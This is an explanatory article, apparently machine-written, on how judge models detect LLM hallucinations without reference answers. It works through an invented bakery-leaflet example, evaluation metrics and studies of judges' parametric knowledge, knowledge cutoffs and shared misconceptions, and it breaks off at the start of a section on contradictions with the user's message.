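# Detecting hallucinations without a reference answer: known falsehoods, contradictions and what escapes them

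## What is left to check when there is no reference answer?

A large language model writes text by predicting what is likely to come next. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers call a false or unfounded statement a hallucination when a model presents it as fact. The easiest way to find hallucinations is to compare the output with a reference answer, which somebody wrote or verified beforehand. Question-and-answer tests for language models do this, but most of what people ask a model for has no reference answer. The checker, who may be a person but is increasingly a second language model (a "judge"), must then rely on other information.

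Suppose the owner of a bakery in Bergen, Norway, tells a model that the bakery opened in 2019 and has 12 staff, 3 of them part-time, and asks for a leaflet for tourists. The bakery, the owner and the leaflet are invented; Bergen and its funicular railway are real. The model's leaflet contains these claims:

- Bergen is the capital of Norway.
- The bakery opened in 2016.
- It is open every day, and it is closed on Sundays.
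- The city's funicular opened in 1921.
- The bakery won a bread prize in 2022.
- It has nine full-time staff.

Only the staff number is right. Norway's capital is Oslo. The funicular opened for passengers on 15 January 1918, according to Fløibanen's *About us*, a page from the company that runs it. In this story, the bakery never won anything. Anyone who knew these facts could mark the leaflet quickly, but a checker usually doesn't know them and has no approved leaflet to compare it with. Even if the owner had written one, many leaflets with different wording would have been just as good.

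### What counts as a hallucination

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace the term to computer vision, where it once described something useful, such as filling in the missing parts of a picture. In language research it came to mean a fault. The definition they treat as standard is generated text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which fits tasks such as translation and summarising, where the model works on a given text. They distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article gives 2019 as the year US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may well be true.

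Because a statement can be true even if the source doesn't support it, researchers distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the given material, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. One model, summarising an article about London's mayoral election, added the year 2016, which was correct but not in the article. The addition was therefore factual but unfaithful. Annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information not in the article, were false. These rates are for models from 2020.

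A chatbot is often given no source, so *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) makes factuality one half of its scheme. A factuality hallucination either contradicts known facts or fabricates something that nobody can verify. The survey's example of fabrication is that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence. The other half is faithfulness. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the supplied context or the output's own logic, as when a model correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. Under this scheme, the leaflet's capital and funicular date are factual contradictions, and the prize is a fabrication. The year 2016 is unfaithful to what the owner wrote, and the opening hours are a logical inconsistency. A later survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation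 Models* (2026), keeps the same two halves.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests from Meta, object that this scheme confuses hallucination with factual error. They keep the two older terms but redefine them for chatbots. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the model's training data. They treat factuality separately, because judging it requires an authority outside the model. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might answer that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo in 2021. That has been wrong since Paris 2024, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where the document says they took place, the answer "Paris" is an intrinsic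 hallucination, even though it is true.

The HalluLens distinction is useful to developers because the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure hallucinates less without knowing any more. The distinction is harder for a checker to use. Someone checking the bakery leaflet cannot search the model's training data, so they cannot tell whether the model made up "1921" or picked it up from an inaccurate website. A checker needs only a test for errors, whatever their source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) makes a related criticism of the split between factuality and faithfulness, which it says conflates where an error comes from with the test used to judge it.

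For checking, it is therefore best to define a hallucination broadly, as a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false, conflicts with the material it should respect, or lacks support in that material. This includes the out-of-date Tokyo answer. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses a definition about as broad, covering incorrect, contradictory and fabricated content.

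A broad definition of hallucination requires someone to specify each time what the output is checked against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every definition presupposes a "reference world" that fixes what is true, a view of that world available to the model, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Relative to these, each claim in an output is true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. They give the example of a model that has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone grading summaries might mark the reply as a hallucination, while someone grading general knowledge might accept it. The status of the leaflet's bread prize also depends on the reference, since the claim is false when checked against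 the world but unknown when checked against the owner's message. For a checker who has only that message and ordinary general knowledge, it is an unverifiable claim, one that the available information neither supports nor contradicts.

### Reference answers, source documents and looked-up evidence

People use "ground truth" for several different things, and a checker who lacks one of them may still have another. A reference answer is stored with the question in a test set, such as "1918" beside "When did Bergen's funicular open?" A source document is supplied with the request, such as a local history the owner pasted in for the leaflet to draw on. Looked-up evidence is what the checker finds after the leaflet is written, such as the funicular operator's web page.

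A source document and a reference answer are poor substitutes for each other. The source may be wrong or run to fifty pages, and it doesn't show what a good leaflet looks like. The journalists' summaries that Maynez and colleagues used as references often contained true details missing from the articles. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested whether a language-model judge could use a reference in place of the source. On news summaries, the judge scored 0.552 with a correct reference summary and no article, and 0.565 with neither, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

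Even with a reference answer, someone has to decide how to treat claims it does not cover. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish two rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual-correctness rule, it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or a specific claim that is untrue. Suppose the reference is "1918" and the true date is 15 January 1918. Both rules accept "1918" and reject "1921" and "June 1918". Only the faithfulness rule marks "15 January 1918" as a hallucination, even though it is true and more informative than the reference.

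Search-based checkers make the vocabulary more confusing still. *SAGE* (2025), which presents one for short answers, describes two older ones for long texts. FActScore splits a text into small factual statements and compares each with Wikipedia pages. SAFE splits the text in the same way, sends a Google query for each statement and reasons about the results. SAGE's own method searches repeatedly, refining as it goes, and the paper calls its evaluation "reference-free". The label is fair in that nobody prepares an answer, but the checker does obtain outside evidence, and such evidence settles the funicular date. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025) applies the same label to a detector that works without any external context and so has much less to check against.

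Some projects use more than one arrangement. In *AdversaRiskQA*, Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would correct false premises planted in questions about health, finance and law. For that test, they gave the judge the verified fact along with each question and response. For long answers, they relied on search, using an adapted version of SAFE.

Strictly speaking, "reference-free" means only that a check uses no reference answer. The check may still use a source document or a search engine, although in the bare case it has neither.

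### What the bare case leaves

Without any of these, a checker still has general knowledge, the user's message and the output. General knowledge is what a judge model retains from its training, or a person from schooling and reading. Its limits need a separate discussion, but it is enough to determine Norway's capital. The checker can get the opening year from the owner's message, and can tell from the leaflet alone that something is wrong with the opening hours.

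If the checker can run the model again, it can check a little more by comparing the answers. If the model wrote in a second leaflet that the bakery had not yet won a prize, this would contradict the first leaflet, so at least one of them would be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that such comparisons detect inconsistency, so they miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

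*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses a typical check without a reference answer. A judge receives a question and an answer, with instructions to look for five warning signs: claims that contradict common knowledge, parts of the answer that contradict each other, suspiciously exact names or figures, certainty about obscure matters, and plausible-sounding inventions. The judge can establish the first two from the text and its background knowledge. The other three are only grounds for suspicion, since an invented prize can read just like a real one. The list omits conflicts with the user's own statements.

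Much checking is done without a reference answer for practical reasons. Kumar and colleagues describe general-purpose judges as currently seeing the user's prompt and the answer, but only sometimes a marking guide or a reference. Public test sets come with answers, but *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* observes that their fixed questions are not the ones any particular user will ask. It adds that most open-ended advice, reasoning and forecasting has no suitable body of reference text. The bakery leaflet belongs to this group.

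Live traffic is the largest case. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot misleads people has to look at real conversations, which come without reference answers. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering models of 2025, reports that 12.7% of claims were incorrect for o3 and 4.5% for the "thinking" version of GPT-5. The share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim was 22.0% for o3 and 4.8% for GPT-5. The error rate for o3 nearly doubles when responses are counted instead of claims, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the unit.

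### Supported, contradicted or neither

Checking a claim against a text means working out how the two relate. The text entails the claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is, and contradicts it if they can't both be true. Otherwise, the two are neutral. Entailment depends on direction. For example, "12 staff, 3 of them part-time" entails "some of the staff work part-time", but the second statement doesn't entail the first. If a text contradicts a claim, however, the claim also contradicts the text.

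Valjakka and colleagues write R ⊨ c when a reference R gives sufficient evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when R contradicts it. Lack of support, R ⊭ c, is a weaker finding than contradiction, but careless checkers often treat the two as the same. The comparison below sets the leaflet against the owner's message and lists the information that would settle each claim.

| Claim in the leaflet | Relation to the owner's message | What settles it |
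|---|---|---|
| Bergen is Norway's capital | Neutral | General knowledge: the capital is Oslo |
| The bakery opened in 2016 | Contradiction | The message, which gives 2019 |
| Open every day; closed on Sundays | Neutral | The leaflet shows that one half is false; the bakery's real hours show which |
| The funicular opened in 1921 | Neutral | A look-up: the operator gives 1918 |
| The bakery won a bread prize in 2022 | Neutral | The owner, or the prize's records |
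| Nine full-time staff | Entailment | The message: 12 − 3 = 9 |

Four of the six are neutral. A checker who flagged everything the message does not support would catch the false claim about the capital, but would also flag a true and harmless remark that Bergen lies on the west coast.

The error about the capital is a known falsehood, a claim that contradicts general knowledge a judge should have without looking anything up. A small change can move a claim out of this class. "Bergen was once Norway's capital" would take a historian to judge, because medieval kings did rule from Bergen for a time. The error about the opening year is an input contradiction, a claim that cannot be true if what the user stated is true. The owner could have misremembered the year, though one would not expect it here. The opening hours are a self-contradiction, two claims by the same model that cannot both be true.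 The model had no basis for either claim, since the owner mentioned no hours.

The funicular date is a specialised error. Some judges may have learned the right year and others not, and nothing in the message or the leaflet will help those that haven't. The prize is harder to check. Many small prizes never appear on the web, so a search that finds no trace of this one proves little, and the surest way to check is to ask the owner.

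The nine full-time staff are there as a trap. The number nine appears nowhere in the message, so a checker that matches words instead of drawing the inference would flag a correct claim. (The inference does assume that everyone who isn't part-time is full-time, which is how most readers would take it.)

### Measuring a check

Measuring how well a check works requires right answers, even if the check itself runs without them. Someone has to establish the truth for a sample of items, which may be single claims or whole responses, and then count the check's correct and incorrect verdicts. An invented sample might contain 100 claims, 20 of them wrong.

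| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the check flags, here 12 of 20, or 0.60. The false positive rate is the share of correct items that it flags, 12 of 80, or 0.15. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors, 12 of 24, or 0.50.

Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If the same check, with the same recall and false positive rate, runs on 1,000 claims of which only 20 are wrong, it finds 12 of the errors but also flags 147 correct claims, so precision drops to about 0.08. Kumar and colleagues therefore avoid using precision on collections of text where the proportion of errors is arbitrary.

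Plain accuracy is misleading in another way. The check in the table gives the right verdict on 80 claims out of 100, but so would a check that never flagged anything. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of wrong items flagged and the share of correct items left alone. For the check in the table, those shares are 0.60 and 0.85, so its balanced accuracy is 0.725. A check that never flags anything gets 0.5, the same as chance.

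Cohen's kappa does a similar job for the agreement between two raters, who may be two people, or a person and a judge. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, and divides by the most that could have remained:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the true labels in the table are treated as one rater and the check as the other, the two agree on 80% of the claims. The check flags 24% of all claims, and 20% of all claims are wrong, so chance would produce agreement on 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.656. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.42, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. For comparison, two human annotators working independently for Valjakka and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.81 on 300 question–answer pairs, but they had reference answers and were allowed to look things up when those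 weren't enough.

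## Which falsehoods can a judge recognise from its own knowledge?

Suppose a judge must decide whether Bergen is the capital of Norway without consulting any source. It can only compare the claim with what it learned in training. Its training text often named Oslo as the capital, so the judge will very probably answer "false". Researchers call such knowledge parametric because it is spread over the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than stored as sentences.

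Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, define the task as estimating the probability that a claim is true, given only the claim's text. In the simplest method they tested, the prompt tells the model that it is an expert fact-checker, gives ten worked examples and asks for a sentence or two of explanation followed by TRUE or FALSE. Under the prompt's rules, one small error in a date or number makes the whole claim false. According to *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), models can settle many claims in this way without any evidence.

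Judging a claim is often easier than producing it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to tell the true version of a fact from a false one before they could supply the answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to supply the answer collapsed, while their ability to recognise it declined more slowly. One likely reason is that a model only has to choose between two words to give a verdict, but has to get each word right to give an answer.

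The same gap appeared in a recent commercial model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4. When Davidson and colleagues asked it for the final scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they showed it a score and asked whether that was correct, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. As a check for errors, it had a recall of 0.88 and a false positive rate of 0.20. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it accepts the right score and rejects the wrong one in 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%, of such disputes. It does the reverse in 0.20 × 0.12, or about 2%. It accepts both scores or neither in the remaining 27%.

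These rates also depend on how plausible the falsehood is. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London".

### What "universally known" could mean

Prompts for these checks often limit the judge to flagging claims that contradict "common" or "universal" knowledge. Taken literally, this would leave almost nothing to flag, because hardly any fact is known to everyone. In practice, these terms could mean what nearly all people know, what can be found in any encyclopedia, or facts on which several models give the same answer.

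In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for prompts that made GPT-3 produce false statements. To keep the task simple, they tried to target only obvious falsehoods, judged by what people commonly know. They collected 20,000 statements from the model, and two contractors labelled each one by how likely a typical person would be to know that it was true or false. In the resulting dataset, CommonClaim, about 60% of the statements were labelled true by common knowledge and 22% false, including "The child of identical twins is also a twin." The other 18% were labelled "neither", which covered opinions and vague or obscure statements, such as the claim that the word "crayfish" has no legal definition in the United States.

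The two contractors gave the same label to only 60.5% of the statements. For 27.7%, one chose true or false and the other chose neither, and for 11.7% they contradicted each other. The rule for combining labels was also generous, because a statement counted as false by common knowledge even if one contractor marked it false and the other marked it neither. The 22% therefore includes statements that one contractor thought a typical person couldn't settle. The researchers had also removed every statement containing a number, so nothing like the leaflet's "1921" could appear.

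An encyclopedia gives a firmer standard. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, and it judges answers by a standard like that of Wikipedia or scientific articles. By that standard, it is false that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, however many people believe it. An outsider tried to pick the true answer from one true and one false option for 100 of the questions, and disagreed with the reference on 7%. Lin and colleagues suspected that haste explained some of the disagreement. Some questions went out of date, and the original authors later removed them. *DISCO* (2025) used the revised version, which has 791 questions.

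Encyclopedias contain far more than any judge reliably remembers, yet they leave out much of what models write. For *LLMPEDIA* (2026), researchers had three families of models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a random sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected web sources. They found 68.4% of the claims true and only about 1% refuted by the sources. For the other 30.5%, the sources could not settle the matter. An encyclopedia cannot show whether these unsettled claims are obscure facts or plausible inventions.

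Agreement between models is the easiest standard to apply, because it needs only a few more queries. But models often disagree about what is true. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was clearly better overall. When the two gave different verdicts on a true statement, GPT 5.4 was still right in about 32% of cases. A rule that flags only what both models reject would miss many errors that one of them detects, and it would still wrongly flag some true statements, because different models share some of their mistakes.

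For a checker, a falsehood is probably most usefully called "known" when ordinary reference works contradict it and the judge would give the right answer if asked directly. A developer can test the second condition by asking the judge before showing it anyone else's answer. The best evidence that this condition matters comes from a study of financial questions.

### When the judge cannot answer the question itself

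For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with full reference answers, arranged as 80 two-turn conversations. One question was how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts under an international standard. Each question took about an hour to write and verify. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a public test set whose reference answers came from GPT-4. They found that 15 of those 40 reference answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, and rewrote them.

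Six models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Experts used the reference answers to label each response three times, and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of responses whose labels gave no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges in two tasks. In single grading, the judge was given one response and labelled it correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it was given one correct and one incorrect response and had to pick the correct one. Each verdict was a majority over five runs, and the judge graded every pair in both orders.

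The judges had also answered the questions as candidates, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it did not. The table shows the agreement between judge and experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, first without a reference answer and then with the human-written one.

| Judge | Pairwise, judge had answered correctly | Pairwise, judge had answered wrongly | Single, judge had answered correctly | Single, judge had answered wrongly |
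|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 → 0.92 | 0.30 → 0.83 | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.16 → 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 → 0.93 | 0.39 → 0.92 | 0.61 → 0.73 | 0.13 → 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 → 0.91 | −0.08 → 0.75 | 0.48 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.63 | 0.31 → 0.54 | 0.08 → 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 → 0.77 | 0.13 → 0.56 | 0.23 → 0.43 | 0.18 → 0.65 |

Single grading is much closer to checking a leaflet, since a checker rarely has a correct and a wrong version side by side. Without a reference, no judge scored above 0.18 in single grading on questions it had answered wrongly. GPT-4o scored 0.16, with a margin of error of 0.14 either way, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

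On the questions they got wrong, the judges mostly lacked the answer rather than the ability to compare. Once they had the right answer, the same judges agreed well with the experts when grading answers to the same questions. Part of the difficulty is surely that these questions are harder for anyone to grade. Having the judge write its own answer first did not solve the problem. In pairwise grading, this raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others, where it compared other answers with its own mistake.

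A reference answer helps a judge because it is correct, regardless of who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa across the five judges was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with a human-written one and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that experts had verified. With a subtly wrong reference, kappa dropped to 0.21, although judges occasionally overruled the reference.

The judges in this study date from 2024, and GPT 5.4's basketball verdicts seem to contradict the result, since that model recognised many scores it couldn't produce. Its balanced accuracy was 0.84, so even if its verdicts were perfect on the half of the games whose scores it could give, they must have been right about 68% of the time on the other half, where guessing would give 50%. A remembered score can seem familiar even when the model can't retrieve it. An invented company's lease payments have never appeared anywhere,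 so the judge has to work them out, and if it makes a mistake, it has nothing else to check its answer against. Recognition therefore probably helps most with single remembered facts and least with answers that need several steps.

### Obscure facts

How well a judge knows a fact depends largely on how often people have written about it. Davidson and colleagues tested this with three kinds of facts from 2002 to 2024: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, which many sources repeat; NBA scores, which fewer do; and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, which hardly anyone mentions after the draw. With very little coverage, the models could neither state a fact nor judge a claim about it. With more coverage, they could judge a claim but not state the fact, and with a lot, they could do both. The models reached this last level for S&P 500 prices from earlier years than for NBA scores. They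 never fully reached it for lottery numbers from any year.

Vazhentsev and colleagues found a similar spread across nine sets of claims. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen false claim as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. On their scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-4.1, working from memory, scored 99.5 on claims that place a city in a country, 84.7 on claims about people and things of widely varying fame, 76.7 on real claims that human fact-checkers had investigated, and 62.8 on fact-checkers' claims in 25 languages. It scored only 80.3 on CommonClaim. Common knowledge should be easy, so the contractors' disagreements over the labels probably explain part of the shortfall.

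A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 98.6 on the cities, almost as high as GPT-4.1, but 51.9 on the multilingual claims. Giving it search results raised the multilingual score to 73.3 and made no real difference on the cities. Its multilingual score was low partly because it lacked knowledge, but also because the small models often refused to give a verdict on claims that weren't in English.

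Developers often choose a small model as judge because it is cheap, but a small model may also accept false statements about facts it lacks. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest of its family, to state less-covered facts, it abstained on most of them, which was sensible given its limited knowledge. It abstained less often when asked to verify them. In smaller models, the ability to reject false statements also declined more than the ability to accept true ones. A small judge without the opening date of Bergen's funicular is therefore more likely to accept the wrong year, "1921", than to reject it or abstain.

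### Misconceptions the judge shares

A judge can also be wrong about a subject that thousands of pages cover, if enough of those pages are wrong. Lin and colleagues call the result an imitative falsehood, a false statement that a model is likely to produce because of its training text. GPT-3, for example, wrongly answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that first cousins are not allowed to marry in California. With its best prompt, it answered 58% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

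Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 produced only "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless, while the largest produced the superstition about seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues also tested the models as judges by measuring whether each assigned higher probability to the true reference answers than to the false ones. No model clearly did better than guessing.

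These results come from older models that had learned mainly to imitate web text, and later training methods improved the scores. The mechanism still matters for choosing a judge, because the answer that reads most naturally may be the false one. *CHORD* (2026), which presents a hallucination detector, still uses TruthfulQA for that reason.

Newer models can make a less obvious mistake, which is to accept a false claim because it accompanies a well-accepted one. *RealFactBench* (2025) describes how Llama 3.1 70B judged claims about diatomaceous earth, a powder that people take as a health supplement. The model rated the claims true because of the powder's accepted role in mineral absorption. It overlooked the lack of evidence that the powder removes toxins from the body, though it had shown elsewhere that it recognised this lack. DeepSeek-V3 distinguished between the two points.

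### Events after the judge's training

Every model has a cutoff, the date after which it has no training data, so a judge can mistake a later discovery for a falsehood. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is an example. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The latest provider-reported cutoff among the models in *BlindToChange* (2026), a test of AI agents from October, was January 2026. A judge with that cutoff was trained on text that describes the hypothesis as open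 and includes a long record of failed proofs, so it may well mark an accurate report of Alpöge's proof as a hallucination.

That case is one example, but *RealFactBench* measured the effect more generally. GPT-4o's fact-checking accuracy fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on claims from after its training. The drop combines accepting false claims and rejecting true ones, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o made the second mistake.

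Reports from January 2026 describe chatbots rejecting true accounts of recent events. Hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an editor at *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied that the capture hadn't happened. Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT then attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also got the news wrong, but Claude and Google's system did not. A few days later, Earp (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the Nobel Peace Prize. *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* reports that ChatGPT persisted in a false claim about recent history.

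*Wired* blamed the knowledge cutoff, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review objected that a cutoff alone would have produced outdated answers every time, and that testers at the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, did not find this. These chatbots can search the web, so their answers also depend on whether they do. A judge without a search tool cannot look up what happened after its cutoff.

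Having the judge skip claims about anything later than its cutoff is an unreliable remedy, because models are poor at identifying where their own knowledge stops. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared how accurately models answered dated factual questions with how often they claimed to know the answers. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on questions dated after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know the answers to those dated up to early 2023. Its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, the gap between actual and claimed knowledge was only one quarter. *LLMLagBench* (2025) also finds real cutoffs hard to establish, even where a developer states one. It warns that a model forced to choose a category, as a judge is when it must answer true or false, may draw on outdated information without any sign that it is doing so.

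A judge can sometimes recognise false claims about events too recent for it to know about. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested a model on 800 invented false claims about eight events outside its knowledge, and asked it to name the basis for each verdict. For claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum, the model reported having no reliable basis in only 17% of cases. General knowledge was often enough, since a judge can reject a claim that the forum implants microchips without any information about that year's meeting. For the Paris Olympics, the collapse of the Baltimore bridge and two other subjects, the share without a basis was between 55% and 63%. These figures rest on the model's own account of its reasons, which may not match what produced the verdicts.

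Training a judge on newer text doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version and trained the models on it, the models began to give the new answer. But when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The new text had not included a statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real news seldom includes one. The researchers found traces of this in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 when they asked which song held a given place in the weekly US singles chart. Both models rejected a random song from the top ten more reliably than the song that had held the same place a week earlier or later. Outdated knowledge may therefore lead a judge to accept obsolete statements as well as reject true ones.

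### Truths that sound false

Some true statements resemble false ones, so a judge may wrongly flag them. The capture of a foreign president would have sounded unlikely even to a judge whose training data ran up to the day before. A judge that has absorbed a popular misconception will accept the myth and flag the correction, such as an accurate remark that first cousins may marry in California. In the *Misinformation playbook* study, the model sometimes cited a claim's resemblance to a known conspiracy theory as the reason for its verdict. All the claims in that group were false, but the same reasoning would also count against a true report of a real conspiracy.

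Rejecting true claims lowers a judge's precision, especially when errors are rare. GPT 5.4 rejected one in five true basketball scores. If only 5% of the claims it checked were wrong, about four out of five of its flags would be false alarms. In practice, a judge would also check well-covered facts, where it rejects a much smaller share of true claims. But if it gives a verdict on every claim, including those it only partly remembers, some of these false alarms will remain.

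### Judging by weighted criteria

Could a better procedure get more out of the same knowledge? Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, built a judge that sees only a question and an answer. It has no source document, no search and no access to the model that wrote the answer. Instead of asking for a verdict outright, they have the judge choose criteria that suit the question, drawing on five headings: factual, logical, semantic, temporal and social. The judge gives each criterion a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and a score from 1 to 10. The overall score is the weighted sum

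s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

and the final result is the average of five such runs.

In their example, the judge scores the answer "Norway" to the question of which country hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics. It weights factual grounding at 60%, and temporal consistency and semantic precision at 20% each. It notes that the Games took place in St. Moritz, Switzerland, and finds no direct problem with the timing, but gives an overall score of 1. Every criterion, including timing, must have scored at or near the minimum to produce a weighted sum that low. The fact about St. Moritz evidently determined the score, and a judge that didn't know it would have gained little from the other two criteria.

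The method improved results. One test used questions from TriviaQA, a public quiz dataset, with answers written by Llama 3.1 8B. An older method that asks a model to assess its own answer scored 56.07, again measured as the area under the ROC curve. The criteria raised this to 66.54, and training raised it to 86.25. Averaged over four datasets, the trained judge scored 88.19 on Llama's answers and 89.62 on those of another small model, Qwen 3 8B. The next best method, which uses a model's internal signals, scored 77.99 and 79.47.

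Most of the gain came from training, and the training used reference answers. Yang and colleagues took questions with known answers, had a model write further answers, and used an automatic measure called BLEURT to score how close each was in meaning to the reference. They converted the result to a label from 1 to 10. The judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, earned a reward of

r = 1 − |s − label| / 9

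so a score of 5 where the label was 2 earned 0.67. Training then made high-reward outputs more likely. The finished judge needs no reference answer when it runs, but references shaped its behaviour.

The main tests used the same measure as the judge's training, counting any answer with a BLEURT similarity to the reference of 0.5 or less as a hallucination. When Yang and colleagues replaced BLEURT with verdicts from a large model, DeepSeek-V3, the trained judge still did well, but its lead almost vanished. It scored 80.42 on TriviaQA, against 79.99 for the best rival. Since the test questions were not in its training set, the judge probably learned fewer new facts than ways to use what it already knew, and perhaps how to predict which answers BLEURT would score highly.

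### Do stronger models catch more?

A stronger judge recognises more falsehoods. On Vazhentsev and colleagues' nine sets of claims, GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 74.7 when both worked from memory with the same prompt. Longer reasoning helps less, because it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Davidson and colleagues found that longer reasoning left the overall quality of verdicts about the same. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept statements, whether true or false, and made Gemini 3 less likely to do so.

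But the models that write the answers also improve, and the errors they stop making are largely the ones that are easiest for a judge to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model makes 100 errors in 1,000 claims, 60 of them known falsehoods, and a newer one makes 30, of which 3 are known falsehoods. A judge that catches every known falsehood and nothing else has a recall of 0.60 on the older model's claims and 0.10 on the newer one's, even though the judge is no worse. The LLMPEDIA figures suggest that current models are already close to the newer model in this example. Reference sources refuted about 1% of the claims and could not settle about 30%, so even if only one in ten of the unsettled claims is false, most of the errors are among them.

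The judge's advantage also shrinks when it resembles the writer. Researchers made up the false basketball scores that GPT 5.4 rejected so well. The model might less readily reject a wrong score it had produced itself, because it would already have found that score likely. Krumdick and colleagues found a related effect in their judges, which on average passed more wrong answers when grading their own responses than when grading those of other models.

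## When does a contradiction with the user's message show a hallucination?

A judge can catch the wrong opening year in the bakery's leaflet by comparing it with the owner's message, even if the judge doesn't know when the bakery opened. The same comparison works for anything else users tell a model about themselves, such as their age, their budget or the medicines they take.

### Comparing the leaflet with the message

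The checker lists the user's assertions, splits the output into separate claims, and compares each claim with the assertions. The assertions may entail a claim, contradict it, or do neither, and the checker reports only the contradictions.

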